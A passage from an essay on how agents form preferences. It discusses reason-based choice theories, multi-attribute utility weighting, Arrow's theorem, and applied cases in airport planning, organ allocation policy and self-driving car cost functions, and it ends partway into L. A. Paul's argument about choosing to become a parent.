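At first, only size and location motivate the buyer. It has read on the broker's sheet that the downtown street is noisy at night, but has given this no thought. After it spends a night in a hotel above a bar, quiet motivates it too.

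| What motivates the buyer | Downtown house | Village house | Present home | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size, location | {central} | {large} | ∅ | downtown, village, present home |
| size, location, quiet | {central} | {large, quiet} | {quiet} | village, downtown, present home |

The buyer's preference between the two new houses has reversed, although the buyer has learned nothing new about either house and weighs every combination of properties as before.

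The same structure fits the custody experiment, in which most people named the same parent whether they were asked to award custody or to deny it. A person who ranks having merits above ∅, and ∅ above having faults, will give both answers without changing that ranking if only merits motivate them when awarding custody and only faults when denying it. If this is what happens, people do form preferences at the moment of choice, but from a more stable ranking.

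Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe several conditions under which a property might motivate someone. The person may only need to have the concept, since we can't care whether the number of grains of sand is odd or even if we never draw that distinction. Or the person may have to understand the property vividly. A policy maker might know that invading an oil-producing country would mean war, but prefer the invasion to investing in renewable energy because only cheap oil motivates them. Once they grasp what a war involves, their preference may reverse. Or a property may motivate people only while they attend to it. Dietrich and List don't choose between these accounts, and their theory works with any of them.

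A traditional decision theorist could try to explain such reversals as ordinary learning, in which the agent has fixed preferences over very detailed outcomes and new information changes only how likely it thinks each one is. But Dietrich and List point out that people often switch back and forth, whereas information usually rules possibilities out for good. They also describe a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that the attractions of wine would reverse his preference for not drinking once he was inside. He already knows about those attractions, so he isn't avoiding information. One could save the traditional explanation by adding even more detailed outcomes, but the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about all of them, which makes the storage problem worse.

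### Two axioms and a theorem

Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can account for an agent's preferences in all its motivational states, provided that those preferences meet two conditions:

- Axiom 1: if two alternatives have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Axiom 2: if further properties begin to motivate the agent, but neither of two alternatives has any of them, the agent's preference between those two stays the same.

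The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences in each state are complete and transitive. It further assumes that if M and M′ are possible motivational states, then so is M ∩ M′, the state that contains only the properties they share. Given these assumptions, the agent satisfies both axioms if and only if some weighing relation generates all its preferences.

A weighing relation guarantees the axioms. Under Axiom 2, for example, the lists of motivating properties for the two alternatives don't change, so their order can't change.

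For the other direction, we construct the weighing relation from the agent's preferences. If the agent ranks x at least as high as y in some state, we count the motivating properties of x as at least as good as those of y. This would fail if another pair of alternatives had the same two lists of properties in another state but the agent ranked them in the opposite order. So suppose that x has the list S and y has the list T in state M, while x′ has S and y′ has T in state M′.

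1. Every property in S and T belongs to both M and M′, so all of them still motivate the agent in the shared state M ∩ M′.
2. Moving from the shared state to M adds only properties that neither x nor y has. By Axiom 2, the agent ranks x and y in M as it does in the shared state.
3. For the same reason, it ranks x′ and y′ in M′ as it does in the shared state.
4. In the shared state, x and x′ both have the list S, and y and y′ both have the list T. By Axiom 1, the agent is indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′.
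5. By transitivity, it ranks x and y in the same order as x′ and y′.

The two pairs therefore can't conflict, though they could without the shared state. For example, a buyer might never consider quiet on its own, but only together with location, size or both. When it considers quiet and location, it might prefer a house whose only motivating property is quiet to one with none. When it considers quiet and size, it might have the opposite preference. This buyer can satisfy both axioms, but no weighing relation can put {quiet} both above and below ∅.

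The plausibility of Axiom 1 depends on what makes a property motivate an agent. If properties motivate us only when we understand them vividly, the axiom implies that a buyer is indifferent between two houses that differ only in ways it doesn't yet understand. A $500 discount on one house would then settle the choice, if a lower price motivates the buyer and counts in a house's favour. Dietrich and List acknowledge that, on this account, the axiom is a substantive claim about psychology. The claim seems false of a buyer that knows it doesn't understand what living downtown would be like, since such a buyer is more likely to leave the houses unranked than to be indifferent between them.

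Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then the idea of Bordeaux with dinner begins to motivate him, his attitude to food becomes more refined, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They reply that another property, sophisticated food, which the vegan restaurant has, must also have begun to motivate him. This reading is reasonable, but someone who may always add a property afterwards will never have to give up the axiom.

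The theory can be tested only if its user says in advance what can motivate people, when it does so, or how they weigh it. Dietrich and List show that even a modest hypothesis of this kind limits the preferences a person can have. If at most three properties can motivate a person at once, each alternative has one of at most 2³ = 8 combinations of those properties, so the person can sort any number of alternatives into at most eight levels of preference. If someone reliably distinguished nine levels at one time, either the hypothesis or the theory would be wrong.

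### Properties that matter differently in combination

Dietrich and List's theory can explain preferences by properties even when a property helps in one setting and does nothing in another, because the agent weighs whole combinations of properties. If a garden adds a lot to a house on a quiet street and very little to a house beside a motorway, the agent can rank {garden, quiet} much higher than we would expect from its parts.

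Dietrich and List also state a stronger version of Axiom 2, under which the preference between two alternatives stays the same even if both have the newly motivating property. If every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, this stronger axiom yields a *separable* weighing relation, meaning that adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. They don't defend the stronger axiom in general, because it rules out cases like the garden.

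But this freedom brings back the storage problem. With 30 properties there are about a billion combinations to weigh, which is no improvement on a list of outcomes. An agent could reduce this number by attending to only a few properties at a time. If no more than three of the 30 ever motivate it together, there are only 4,526 combinations to weigh. Or it could follow Pollock and compute the value of most combinations from their parts, storing only the exceptions. Dietrich and List can also reply that the weighing relation may be just a disposition, which the agent neither stores as a list nor can consciously access. That is enough for a theory that predicts behaviour, but an agent that has to state its preferences before it acts needs a relation it can compute.

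A weighing relation can also contain a cycle even though the agent's preferences are transitive in every motivational state. Dietrich and List give an example with three cars, each with two of three properties.

| | Fast | Big | Environmentally friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummer | yes | yes | no |
| Beetle | yes | no | yes |
| Hybrid | no | yes | yes |

The agent ranks {fast} above {big}, {big} above {friendly}, and {friendly} above {fast}. No car on the market has only one of these properties, so the agent never has to rank all three single properties at once. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only friendly, an agent motivated by all three properties would have to rank these cars in a single order, and the cycle would disappear. Dietrich and List prove that cycles can't arise if, for every possible combination of properties, some alternative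 has exactly those properties.

A car dealer could exploit such a cycle by choosing what to talk about. Suppose the agent owns the Hybrid. The dealer talks about speed and size, and the agent pays to swap the Hybrid for the Beetle. Then the dealer talks about size and the environment, and the agent pays to swap the Beetle for the Hummer. Finally the dealer talks about speed and the environment, and the agent pays to get the Hybrid back. Unlike Gustafsson's professor, this agent has no cycle in its preferences at any one moment, so it could pass a test for transitivity and still lose money.

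### Reasons as scales

Many reasons come in degrees, and a yes-or-no property such as "large" captures them only roughly. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, use a separate utility scale for each reason. In their example, someone deciding whether to install a fire alarm imagines a world much like the actual one but with an alarm. The person compares it with a world without an alarm on one scale for safety, another for cost, and a third that takes both into account.

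They turn this picture into a formal logic. The formula p ≽₁ q is true if the situation the agent imagines for p scores at least as high on scale 1 as the situation it imagines for q. If p is "I install an alarm", p scores better than its negation on safety and worse on cost. The combined scale determines the overall preference. In the basic logic, this scale need not depend on the others in any particular way, so it could be their average, their minimum or something else.

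The logic can also express reasons about reasons. For example, a driver may have a financial reason to be glad that safety favours a low-powered car, since low-powered cars are cheaper.

Because the agent compares imagined situations, its preferences depend on what it happens to imagine. Osherson and Weinstein show that the buyer can therefore prefer buying one of the two new houses to staying put without preferring either particular house to staying put. The buyer might picture the village house in sunshine when it thinks of "one of the new houses", and in the rain when it thinks of "the village house". To rule this out, they require that if the situation the agent imagines for a broad description also fits a narrower one, the agent imagines the same situation for both.

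Osherson and Weinstein say that how people combine reasons seems largely hidden from introspection, but that combining them must be feasible because people do it all the time. Their logic therefore simply gives the agent a combined scale. Because the scale assigns a number to every situation, it ranks any two of them. Dietrich and List's framework leaves more room for incomplete preferences. Although their theorem assumes complete preferences, they note that if an agent can't compare two combinations of properties, its preferences will have a gap.

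### Which properties count as reasons?

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's theory as essentially "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts use to advise firms and governments, also derives preferences over options from preferences over combinations of aspects. It normally holds the list of aspects fixed, while Dietrich and List let the aspects that count depend on the situation.

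Schwarz doubts that the added flexibility explains as much as Dietrich and List claim. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) extends the theory to properties that an option has only in a particular context. This would cover Erna, the dinner guest, for whom taking an apple is rude only when nothing else is left in the bowl. But Schwarz points out that a theory with a fixed list of aspects can also handle such cases if politeness is on the list.

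A more serious problem is how to tell which properties the agent has selected. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist could say that only the colour of the cup motivates you and still predict your choice correctly. We could exclude this by defining the selected properties as those that are reasons for your preference, which Schwarz suggests Dietrich and List may have in mind. But then they can't use selected properties to explain what a reason is, and it becomes unclear why a change of attention should change the selection. In practice, varying the situation helps to identify the selected properties. If you still choose coffee when the cups are swapped, the colour was not your reason. But this test requires more than one choice, and a house buyer may make only one.

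Schwarz also argues that the theory covers only some of what we call reasons. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But when we describe the outcomes fully, it is raining in both, and one is better because you stay dry. The rain is a reason because it links the umbrella to something you care about. Similarly, a plan to build a nightclub next door is a reason not to buy the downtown house, but only because the buyer cares about quiet. Dietrich and List's theory starts from what the agent cares about in the outcomes, and has to leave links of this kind to the agent's beliefs.

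Even when we know which properties motivate an agent, we can ask whether they *should*. Dietrich and List treat the first question, which properties do motivate people, as a matter for psychology. The choice of properties can make a large difference, as they show with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate. They receive $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. Assume that both players have the same weighing relation, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the payments that motivate them. Whatever the other player does, a player motivated only by their own payment does better by not cooperating, while a player motivated by both payments, who compares totals of $4, $3 and $2, does better by cooperating.

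Dietrich and List say that the theory can be supplemented with standards for which properties an agent ought to consider or how it ought to weigh them. A theory of self-interest would include only properties that affect the agent, while utilitarianism would include everyone's welfare. If the standard counts others' welfare, we can say that a reckless driver overlooks a reason, since the danger to others counts against his driving whether or not it motivates him. But the standard has to come from outside the theory, so someone who agrees with Hume that reason can't criticise our ultimate desires could accept the whole theory and reject every such standard.

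The theory helps identify the source of a disagreement. If a couple prefer different houses because one of them hasn't considered the noise downtown, they may agree after spending a night there. If they have considered the same properties but weigh them differently, another visit is less likely to help.

### Has the missing preference only moved?

The buyer started without a ranking of the houses, and it may be no better off if it now has to rank {large, quiet} against {central}. Dietrich and List themselves say that one can redescribe the weighing relation as a more fundamental preference over alternatives as the agent perceives them. For example, someone who sees a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them, but may start to prefer one after learning to tell them apart, even though their fundamental preference hasn't changed. On that description, the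 theory explains one set of preferences by another.

Weighing combinations of properties still helps the buyer, because the same few properties recur in many houses. Once it has weighed two combinations, it can settle its preference between any two houses that have them, perhaps including houses it has never seen. It can also ask itself a more specific question. It may be unable to say whether it prefers the village house, but able to say whether it would give up living near the centre for space and quiet. If it can't answer that question either, the theory offers no further way to find the answer.

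Pollock also asks where the stored values come from. He describes a woman who longs to travel abroad, then finds that the flights bore her, she hates the food and strangers frighten her. Her desire was a kind of prediction, and it was wrong. She may still believe that she likes travel after several miserable trips. Pollock concludes that the basic source of value for people is how much they like the situation they are in. They learn from experience which features of the world tend to raise or lower that liking, and store the result. Because people can have false beliefs about their situation, he counts how much they would like it if they knew the truth. A machine that convinced him he had found a unified theory of physics would make him content, but he wants to actually find the theory.

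On this account, the explanation ends in a feeling rather than in another ranking. It also suggests why a small discount may fail to produce a preference. Pollock thinks that people sense how much they like something much as they judge lengths by eye. We can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, but we can't see a very small difference. The buyer might then lack a preference because the difference is too small to feel, as with the traveller's suitcases. Pollock doesn't show that there is always such a difference, and the account helps least where the buyer most needs help, since the buyer has no record of how much it likes living downtown.

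Dietrich and List's theory also doesn't explain changes in how an agent weighs properties, because it holds the weighing relation fixed and lets only the motivating properties vary. A buyer may consider exactly the same properties at thirty and at sixty, but give much more weight to quiet at sixty. The theory can describe the buyer at each age with a different weighing relation, but it can't explain how one relation turns into the other.

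## Can many aspects be combined into one ranking?

A buyer that cares more about quiet at sixty than at thirty has changed how it trades quiet off against everything else. Decision analysts describe such trade-offs numerically by scoring each option on each aspect, multiplying every score by a weight for that aspect, and adding up the results. This is the simplest model in multi-attribute utility theory, which Keeney and Raiffa turned into a practical method in a 1976 textbook. The model can rank any number of houses once the buyer has supplied the scores and weights, but a buyer that couldn't rank three houses may have no weights to supply.

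### Scores and weights

Each score runs from 0 for the worst available option on an aspect to 1 for the best. On price, the present home scores 1 and the downtown house, at $220,000, scores 0. The village house costs $30,000 less than the downtown house, so it scores 30/220, or 0.14, if every dollar counts the same. Comfort takes more judgment, and Van der Weide and colleagues break it down into size and quietness. The houses' sizes span 50 square metres, and the present home is 10 square metres larger than the smallest, so it scores 0.2 on size. If the buyer gives the suburb 0.6 for quietness and counts size and quietness equally, the present home scores 0.4 on comfort.

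The table shows illustrative scores and the totals for two sets of weights, given in the order price, centrality, comfort.

| | Price | Centrality | Comfort | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present home | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Downtown house | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Village house | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

With the second set, for example, the village house gets 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.59. The buyer should stay where it is under the first set of weights and move to the village under the second. If the weight on centrality stays at 0.3, the advice changes when the weight on price drops below 0.39. The downtown house comes first only if the weight on centrality is at least 0.45.

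A buyer who can't say whether comfort deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 may still have an opinion about what the weights are worth in dollars. In the first set, price has a weight of 0.5 over a range of $220,000, so each 0.1 of weight is worth $44,000. Moving from the present home to the village house gains half the range of centrality, worth $66,000, and 0.6 of the range of comfort, worth about $53,000. The total is about $119,000, less than the price of $190,000. With the second set, the same two gains are worth $286,000, more than the price.

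### When we can add the scores

Adding up the values of separate aspects assumes that an improvement on one aspect is worth the same whatever the other aspects are like. If a garden is worth more on a quiet street than beside a motorway, no single weight on gardens would be right for both houses.

Keeney (1975) states the condition that rules this out in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. Two aspects are *preferentially independent* of the others if the agent's trade-offs between those two don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, the buyer would pay the same amount for a given gain in centrality however comfortable the house was. If there are at least three aspects and every pair meets this condition, a sum of scores can represent the agent's ranking, given some technical assumptions. The scores may need to follow a curve, since the first $10,000 may matter less to the buyer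 than the last. Analysts can check the condition by asking the agent about these trade-offs. Keeney describes a study of a small school district in which Roche confirmed the condition for nine officials before building an additive function for dividing money among English, science, mathematics and social studies.

A weighted sum ranks outcomes that the agent would get for certain, but it may rank gambles wrongly. Suppose a house buyer cares only about price and comfort. One lottery ticket gives an even chance of a cheap, comfortable house or an expensive, uncomfortable one. Another gives an even chance of a cheap, uncomfortable house or an expensive, comfortable one. If the buyer's utility is a weighted sum, the two tickets are equally good, because each gives an even chance of the low price and an even chance of comfort. But a buyer who dreads getting a house that is both expensive and uncomfortable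 will prefer the second ticket.

Keeney's main theorem covers both kinds of buyer. An aspect is *utility independent* of the others if the agent's preferences among gambles on that aspect alone don't depend on the levels of the others. Suppose there are at least three aspects, one of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the agent's utility function has one of two forms:

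u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here u₁ is the score on the first aspect, and k₁ is the utility of an outcome that is best on the first aspect and worst on all the others. The extra constant k in the second form makes the utility of the best possible outcome equal 1. The first form applies if k₁ to kₙ add up to 1, and the second applies otherwise.

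With only two aspects, each has to be utility independent of the other. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 0.6. The second ticket always leads to exactly one good aspect, so it is worth 0.6. The first gives an even chance of two good aspects or none, so it is worth (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. This buyer is content if at least one aspect of the house is good. If both constants are 0.4, the second ticket is worth only 0.4, and the buyer prefers the first because each aspect adds more value when the other is also good.

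Either form solves most of the storage problem Pollock raised. With thirty aspects, the buyer needs only thirty scales and thirty constants, and it never has to consider trade-offs among more than two aspects at once. Keeney thinks both forms can be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly. He also calls measuring the decision maker's preferences the weakest link in the analysis.

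### Finding the weights

One common way to find the weights is to compare improvements. The buyer imagines a house that is worst on all three aspects, costing $220,000, as far out as the suburb and as uncomfortable as the downtown house. We ask which one aspect the buyer would improve from worst to best. If the buyer chooses price, we give that improvement 100 points and ask how much the others are worth by comparison. If the answers are 60 for centrality and 40 for comfort, we divide each number by the total of 200 to get the first set of weights. A buyer that chose comfort first, and thought the other two improvements were each worth three-quarters as much, would get the second set.

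We can also use gambles to find the weights, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did to measure utility. If the buyer's utility is a weighted sum, a weight of 0.5 on price means that the buyer is indifferent between a house that costs nothing but is worst on centrality and comfort, and an even chance of a house that is best on everything or worst on everything. If the buyer's answers about gambles imply different weights from its answers about improvements, either some of its answers are wrong or its utility is not a weighted sum.

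Both methods specify how large an improvement the buyer should imagine, unlike simply asking whether price is more important than comfort. Price may matter a great deal when houses differ by $200,000 and hardly at all when they differ by $500. So the weight given to an aspect has to change when the range being compared changes.

Suppose the broker adds a mansion for $440,000, no more central than the downtown house and no more comfortable than the village house. The price scale must now extend to $440,000, which raises the village house's price score from 0.14 to 0.57. If the buyer keeps its first set of weights, the village house scores 0.63 and overtakes the present home, which scores 0.58, so a house the buyer does not intend to buy has changed its choice. To avoid this, the buyer has to double the weight on price relative to the other two, because the range of prices has doubled. After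 we rescale the weights to add up to 1, the present home scores 0.72 and the village house 0.61, which restores the original order.

### Counting aspects instead

The buyer can tell which of two houses is better on each aspect, so it could try to avoid numbers by comparing the houses in pairs and preferring the one that is better on most aspects. The village house beats the present home on centrality and comfort, and both beat the downtown house on price and comfort. This ranks the village house first, the present home second and the downtown house last. However, the method ignores the size of each difference, so the present home's $190,000 price advantage counts as one aspect against two.

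The method doesn't always give a ranking. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published an experiment in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

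A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. A student who prefers whichever partner is better on most aspects will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Of the 62 students, 17 had this cycle. If they had been careless, some students should have had the reverse cycle, but none did. The other 45 chose consistently, 21 of them ranking the partners by intelligence and 12 by looks. The class as a whole also had this cycle, preferring A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29.

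May connected these results with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951. Arrow was thinking of voters, but we can replace each voter with an aspect. We then want a method that takes the ranking of the options on each aspect and produces one complete and transitive ranking overall. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

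- It works whatever the rankings on the separate aspects are.
- If one option is better than another on every aspect, it is better overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each aspect orders those two.
- No single aspect always decides the overall order, whatever the others are like.

Majority counting meets all four conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The 21 students who followed intelligence avoided the cycle, perhaps by letting one aspect decide. An agent that never meets certain combinations of rankings doesn't need a method that works for those combinations, so it could give up the first condition.

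Weighted scores relax the third condition because they take account of how much better one house is on each aspect, not just which one is better. Suppose the village house cost $5,000. The present home would still be cheaper, less central and less comfortable, so the order of the two houses on each aspect would not change. But with the first set of weights, the village house would now score 0.84 and rank above the present home.

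Scores alone don't avoid the theorem, however. Amartya Sen later proved that Arrow's result still holds if the scores on each aspect have their own units and we have no way to compare a unit of one with a unit of another. The weights supply this comparison and so let the buyer avoid Arrow's theorem, but they are also the part of the model the buyer knows least about.

### An airport for Mexico City

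In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. Richard de Neufville, Keeney and Raiffa worked with the ministry on the analysis. According to Keeney, their first model used six aspects to compare ways of dividing domestic, international and military aircraft among possible airports. The aspects were capacity, cost, safety, social disruption, noise and travel time to the airport. The utility function came from interviews with one man, the Director of Airports.

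De Neufville and Keeney described a second model, which compared strategies for the government and added less tangible aspects, including political effects, prestige and how easily the government could change course later. Keeney says the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations, but that its influence on the final decision was unclear.

Borins, who knew Raiffa, later compared the advice with what happened. The ministry had wanted to close the old airport and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometres to the north. Raiffa advised upgrading the old airport before making such a large and irreversible commitment. The government took land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition stopped the project, and the government gave up its claim to the land in 2001. Meanwhile, the old airport grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year.

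Borins thinks the advice was prescient. It succeeded largely because better avionics and pricing let existing airports handle more flights, and because neighbours resisted new airports. But neither fact shows whether the director had put the right weight on noise. A model with quite different weights might also have recommended waiting, since waiting kept both options open. And even if the weights matched the director's preferences exactly, they were one official's view of how much noise other people should put up with.

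The exercise also seems to have helped the ministry clarify its aims, because an organisation that starts with a favourite site has to say what the site is supposed to achieve and whether another plan would achieve more of it. In a study for the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde, Keeney measured several board members' preferences over aspects such as retained earnings, salaries and professional skills, solely to help them see where they disagreed.

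### Livers and the Pareto frontier

When a donor dies in the United States, a set of rules ranks the patients who could receive the liver, and each in turn gets the offer until one accepts. If the rules consider only who is sickest, livers reach urgent patients all over the country, but they also travel further, which costs more and can damage the organ. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of rules for striking this balance. The simplest to state gives most patients the score

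score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital

and offers the liver to the highest scorer first. Urgency comes from a standard formula called MELD. (The most critical patients nearby come before everyone else, whatever the scores.) Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, and another has 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 30 and 29, and the sicker patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.02, they score 25 and 28, and the nearer one does. If λ is 0, distance doesn't count at all.

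Many people who have no opinion about λ do have opinions about its effects. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore reran the allocation of livers 20 times for each version of the rules, using American records from 2010 and 2011. According to Wang, they tested hundreds of versions and recorded the total number of deaths, how unequal access was between regions, how far livers travelled, and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the Pareto frontier. They could reject a version without using any weights if it led to more deaths, longer journeys and less equal access than another. Among the versions on the frontier, reducing deaths always made something else worse, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

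Some gains don't require such a choice. Bertsimas and colleagues also replaced MELD with a machine-learning score that predicts who will die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In the simulations under the regional rules then in force, this saved an average of 418 lives a year. Better predictions may improve one aspect while giving up little on the others. Looking for such improvements before arguing about weights makes sense.

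A frontier also leaves policymakers more options than a choice of weights would. Suppose the broker finds the buyer a flat that scores 0.3 on each of price, centrality and comfort. The flat is on the frontier because each of the other three homes scores 0.14 or less on some aspect. But it would never rank first under any set of weights, since its total is always 0.3 and one of the other homes always totals at least 0.44. A buyer that wants to avoid doing badly on any aspect might still choose the flat. Policymakers who think no region should fall too far behind might reason similarly.

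Eventually somebody has to adopt one rule. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes how one was chosen for lung transplants. Since March 2023, each patient's place in the queue has depended on a weighted sum of five kinds of points, for urgency, expected survival after the transplant, ease of delivering the organ, difficulty of finding a match, and being a child or a previous living donor. People mostly agreed on which factors to include but argued about how to weight them.

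The weights were hard to choose partly because nobody could predict their effects. More points for patients who are hard to match might make access fairer, but might also lead to more deaths among the sickest. Committees used to propose a rule, wait for a simulation and try again. Redesigning kidney allocation this way took a decade and well over 30 simulated policies. Papalexopoulos and colleagues trained a model to approximate the simulator, so that committee members could specify the results they wanted and get the weights that came closest to producing them. The researchers projected about 20% fewer deaths on the lung waiting list. Independent simulations by the national transplant registry projected 40% fewer, so the effects were still uncertain.

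*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* instead searches for the weights that minimise deaths without increasing the current burden of travel. This avoids asking how many miles a life is worth, but only by treating the current amount of travel as the right limit.

The organisation that sets these policies, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), also asked the public to compare attributes. HRSA's *Continuous Distribution*, a page by the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that in 2023 participants saw two attributes at a time and said which would be more important, all else being equal. OPTN (2023) combined the answers into "overall preferences". Unless the participants all had the same range in mind for each attribute, asking them this has the same flaw as asking whether price is more important than comfort. The answers also concern points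 in a queue, but the participants may have cared more about deaths and fairness, and even experts need a simulator to work out how the points affect those.

The liver committee worked partly in the opposite direction. OPTN (2025) reports that in May 2025 its members split into groups to list the results they wanted from the new score and to draft weights for it. They wanted patients in the most urgent categories, and those with a MELD score of 35 or more, at the top of the list. They were surer of these rankings than of any weight, and could reject weights that violated them.

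HRSA then told the network to stop work on the new scores. The committee learned of this in July and was assured that the work was paused, not cancelled (OPTN, 2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that work would resume once the network had corrected problems found in a review. HRSA also set up a group to deal with organs that go to patients out of sequence, a practice that shows a formula may rank every patient without determining who gets the organ. This had become more common for lungs after the weighted score was introduced, and according to HRSA (2026), the network has proposed changes to the lung policy in response.

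### The cost function of a self-driving car

A self-driving car combines aspects in the same way, many times a second. In the usual design, according to Wang, the planning software assigns each candidate path a cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in the lane and energy use. The car then takes the path with the lowest cost.

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist. Waiting has a safety penalty of 1 and a progress penalty of 6, while overtaking has a penalty of 3 for each. If both weights are 1, the total penalty is 7 for waiting and 6 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. If engineers double the weight on safety, the totals become 8 and 9, so the car waits. The weights therefore determine how much risk the cyclist bears to save the passenger time.

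Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios and adjusting the numbers until the car drives acceptably. Much of the research looks for ranges of weights that work reliably in many driving conditions. Wang points out that no one claims the resulting weights are a defensible judgment about how to distribute risk, although some philosophers think the main ethical question is how to distribute small risks in ordinary driving.

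The engineers have a good practical reason for using a single number, because the car has no time to consult people before it passes a cyclist. The transplant network also has limited time, since a liver has to reach a patient within hours, and it too uses a fixed formula when an organ arrives. But the network showed people the consequences of several formulas beforehand and asked which they would accept. Car makers could do this too, by simulating a year of traffic under different weights and publishing the resulting injuries, delays and near misses.

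### Do the weights report a preference?

Keeney says that working out a utility function helps a decision maker "get his preferences straight". This could mean discovering preferences he already had or forming them for the first time.

In some cases the weights do seem to reflect trade-offs a person already has. Keeney describes an experiment by Yntema and Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with different combinations of cloud height, visibility and fuel. The researchers built a utility function for each pilot, then asked the pilot to choose between forty pairs of situations and compared the choices with those the function implied. They found the match satisfactory. The pilots were experienced and had landed in many kinds of weather, so they had had ample opportunity to develop stable trade-offs.

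The house buyer has had no such opportunity. When it says that centrality is worth 60 points and comfort 40, it may be making up the trade-off on the spot. Like the people who compared Slovic's gift packages, it could also answer every question about improvements carefully and still choose a house with a lower total score.

Creating a preference in this way can be reasonable. The buyer can check what its weights imply, such as paying $286,000 for the gains that the village house offers, and change them if the sum seems absurd. If it still accepts the weights after checking several implications, it has a preference it can state and explain, whether or not it had one before. The liver committee can check its weights in the same way against its list of required rankings. But the members' firm judgments were about clear cases, and many sets of weights may satisfy all of them. Those sets can still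 rank a moderately sick patient nearby and a somewhat sicker one far away in different orders. Whichever set the committee adopts will rank these two patients, although the members may never have agreed on who should come first.

Someone who presents one set of weights without mentioning others that are just as reasonable hides a missing preference. Suppose the buyer finds both of its sets acceptable and an analyst averages them, giving 0.4 to price and 0.3 each to centrality and comfort. The present home then scores 0.52 and the village house 0.51. The analyst can report a winner, but the buyer has no more reason to stay than before. It would learn more from both columns of the table, which show that the downtown house loses either way and that the choice between the other two depends on how much the buyer will pay for comfort. On the view that several rankings can be permissible, the buyer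 doesn't yet prefer either of those two homes.

By this standard, the car is the most worrying of the three real cases. The airport analysts knew whose preferences they were measuring, and the liver researchers showed openly which choice they had not made. The engineers' weights come from scenarios in which somebody could say what good driving looked like. On the road, the same weights also determine what the car does in cases where the engineers would have disagreed, and nobody can tell from the car's behaviour which cases those are.

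## Can an agent know what to prefer among outcomes it has never met?

Engineers can test a car's weights only in situations they have thought of, and the house buyer can check its own weights only against houses it can picture. Sooner or later the car and the buyer will each meet an outcome that is new to them, and how far their existing preferences help depends on what is new about it. The outcome may combine familiar aspects in an unfamiliar way, like the first house the buyer has seen that is both central and quiet. It may involve an experience the agent can't imagine without having had it, which some philosophers think is true of becoming a parent. Or it may be something the agent has never thought of.

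### New combinations of familiar aspects

In the example of Dietrich and List's model, the buyer ranked {large, quiet} first, then {central}, then {large}. Now the broker finds a small house on a quiet street in the centre. The buyer has never weighed {central, quiet}, but may be able to work out where it ranks. Suppose that adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. The buyer ranks {central} above {large}, so adding quiet to both puts {central, quiet} above {large, quiet}, previously its first choice, and the new house comes first.

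If the properties interact, the same reasoning can give a wrong answer without warning. For example, the only quiet streets in the centre may be those where the cafés have closed. The buyer likes the centre because it is fun, so a quiet street there would lack most of what the buyer wants from the area. The buyer could check every pair and triple of properties for such effects, but it would do better to know why it likes each property. If it wants quiet for sleeping and the centre for company, it can foresee that a deserted centre will let it sleep but won't provide company.

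### Becoming a parent

Some outcomes seem to contain an aspect that the agent has no way to evaluate. The best-known example comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that a choice made on that basis is not rational, whether the person chooses to have a child or to remain childless. The argument runs roughly as follows:

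1. To choose by expected utility, a person needs a utility for each outcome.
2. The utility of having a child depends partly on what being a parent is like for that person.
3. The person can find out what it is like only by becoming a parent.
4. So, before choosing, the person can't assign a utility to having a child, and can't compare it with remaining childless.

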